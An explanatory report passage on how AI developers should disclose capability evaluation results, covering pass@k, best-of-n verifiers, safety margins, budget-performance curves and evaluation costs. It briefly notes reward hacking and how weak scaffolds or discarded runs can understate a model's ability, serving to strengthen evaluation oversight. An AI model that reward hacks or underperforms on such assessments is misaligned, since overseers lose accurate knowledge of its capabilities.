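| Score | What the company should disclose | How it could get a low score | Safety margin |
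|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Runs and successes for each task, token budget, prompt, scaffold | Short runs, a poor scaffold, impossible tasks | A pass mark far below 50% |
| Pass@k | The same, plus how it chose *k* and varied the attempts | A small *k*, nearly identical attempts | A larger *k* than the lab would use today |
| Best-of-n | The same, plus the verifier's error rates and the treatment of reward hacking | A weaker verifier than its researchers use | Room for a better verifier |
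| Cost per accepted result | The same, plus prices, staff hours and the human comparison | List prices, unnecessary manual checks, an unusually cheap human comparison | Room for lower prices |

For every score, the company should disclose all its failures, including the runs it discarded. A company can sensibly leave out a run spoiled by a technical fault, but if it discards runs after seeing the results, it could discard its only success. A fixed rule for invalid runs would prevent this. AISI's checklist for its own elicitation experiments includes settling on a specific type of analysis, running a pilot and reporting negative as well as positive results.

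Some of this information would help competitors, since a precise description of how a lab screens research ideas is close to a trade secret. The test cases used in screening would also lose their value if they leaked into training data. CSIS suggests that developers disclose enough for auditors to do their work without publishing anything that would enable misuse or theft. A company could publish the number of attempts, the token budgets and the verifier's error rates, and show the verifier only to an auditor.

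The right pass mark for pass@1 depends on how many attempts the company could afford and how it would check them. If it could afford 200 attempts and had a good automatic check, a success rate of 1.5% per attempt would give it a 95% chance of at least one success, so a pass mark of 50% would be more than 30 times too high. If people have to check every run, 50% may be about right.

For pass@*k*, the company should allow for the attempts it will be able to buy before its next assessment. If it expects the price of a run to fall by half, a budget that pays for 200 attempts today will pay for 400. For best-of-*n*, it can report pass@*n* alongside as an upper bound. In the example, best-of-200 is 5% for the research idea and pass@200 is 100%, so a better reviewer could raise the success rate by up to 95 percentage points.

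The margin also has to cover later models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, an institute concerned with the dangers of AI, finds that a model needs roughly 25 times as much computing during use to match one trained with ten times as much. A company could therefore get a rough preview of the larger model before training it by running its current model with 25 times the usual computing. AISI also considers elicitation a promising way to make such forecasts.

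The preview would probably underestimate research ability. MIRI reports that larger models gain more from each extra token on harder and longer tasks, and that every model's performance levels off at some budget. New abilities can also appear during a single model's development and make an interim assessment out of date, as happened when the newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower.

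### Reporting a curve instead of a score

Several researchers have proposed reporting performance across a range of budgets. In his 2026 ICML talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown called for plots of performance against compute and for preparedness frameworks that account for realistic heavy use. AISI already tests frontier models at several budgets and recommends publishing these curves, especially when performance may still be rising. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend using the same range of budgets and the same rules for attempts when comparing model generations.

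METR (2026) points out in a note on metrics that the score at one fixed cost is sufficient for most purposes if performance reliably levels off at a fairly low cost. That score is less useful when performance keeps rising at high cost.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple test for levelling off. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget and y(B/2) the score at half that budget, the remaining rate of growth is

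[y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Growth here is the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in budget, and it counts as weak if it is below one point. A model that scores 40% with 15 million tokens and 41% with 30 million is still gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so its 41% is a lower bound. By this test, all six models were still improving at the largest budget on TerminalBench, as were all ten on AISI's narrow hacking tasks.

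Giving agents more time does not always raise their scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimated redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The score was R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With no extra information, more time lowered the agents' average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they went further with a wrong approach. With information about the interface, more time raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, agents scored 0.75 regardless of the time budget. A company that published only the curve for uninformed agents might conclude that extra computing was useless.

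Publishing a curve also doesn't settle whether a rare success counts, because someone still has to choose what goes on the vertical axis. In the curves of McFadyen and colleagues, a run gets credit for any correct submission, so the curves can never fall. For a research threshold, a more informative curve would show the chance of getting a correct result that the lab's own verifier accepts, plotted against total spending on runs and checks.

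On that curve, if the true success rate is 0.5%, the chance of getting a fast program reaches 80% after about 320 runs, or $6,400, and 92% at the $10,000 limit, plus a little for reviews. But if the company relied only on the AI reviewer, its chance of picking a sound research idea would level off at about 5%, however many ideas the agent produced. A framework could combine the positions by setting a point on the curve (such as an 80% chance of a correct, accepted result for no more than five times the human cost) so that the fast program counts but the research idea does not.

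Producing these curves is expensive. AISI finds that an agent typically uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. Its hacking runs, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each. If cost rises in proportion, a billion-token attempt costs at least $200, and 200 attempts at a single task cost at least $40,000. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), rising computing costs are already squeezing outside evaluators, and some say they get far less time with new models before release.

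A large developer could easily pay $40,000 for one task, but a small evaluator might have to choose between one full curve and many rough scores. AISI is trying to reduce the cost by finding the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks, and by forecasting expensive results from cheaper runs. Until those forecasts are reliable, the developer could run the costly tests itself and let outside evaluators choose the tasks, inspect the logs and repeat a sample.
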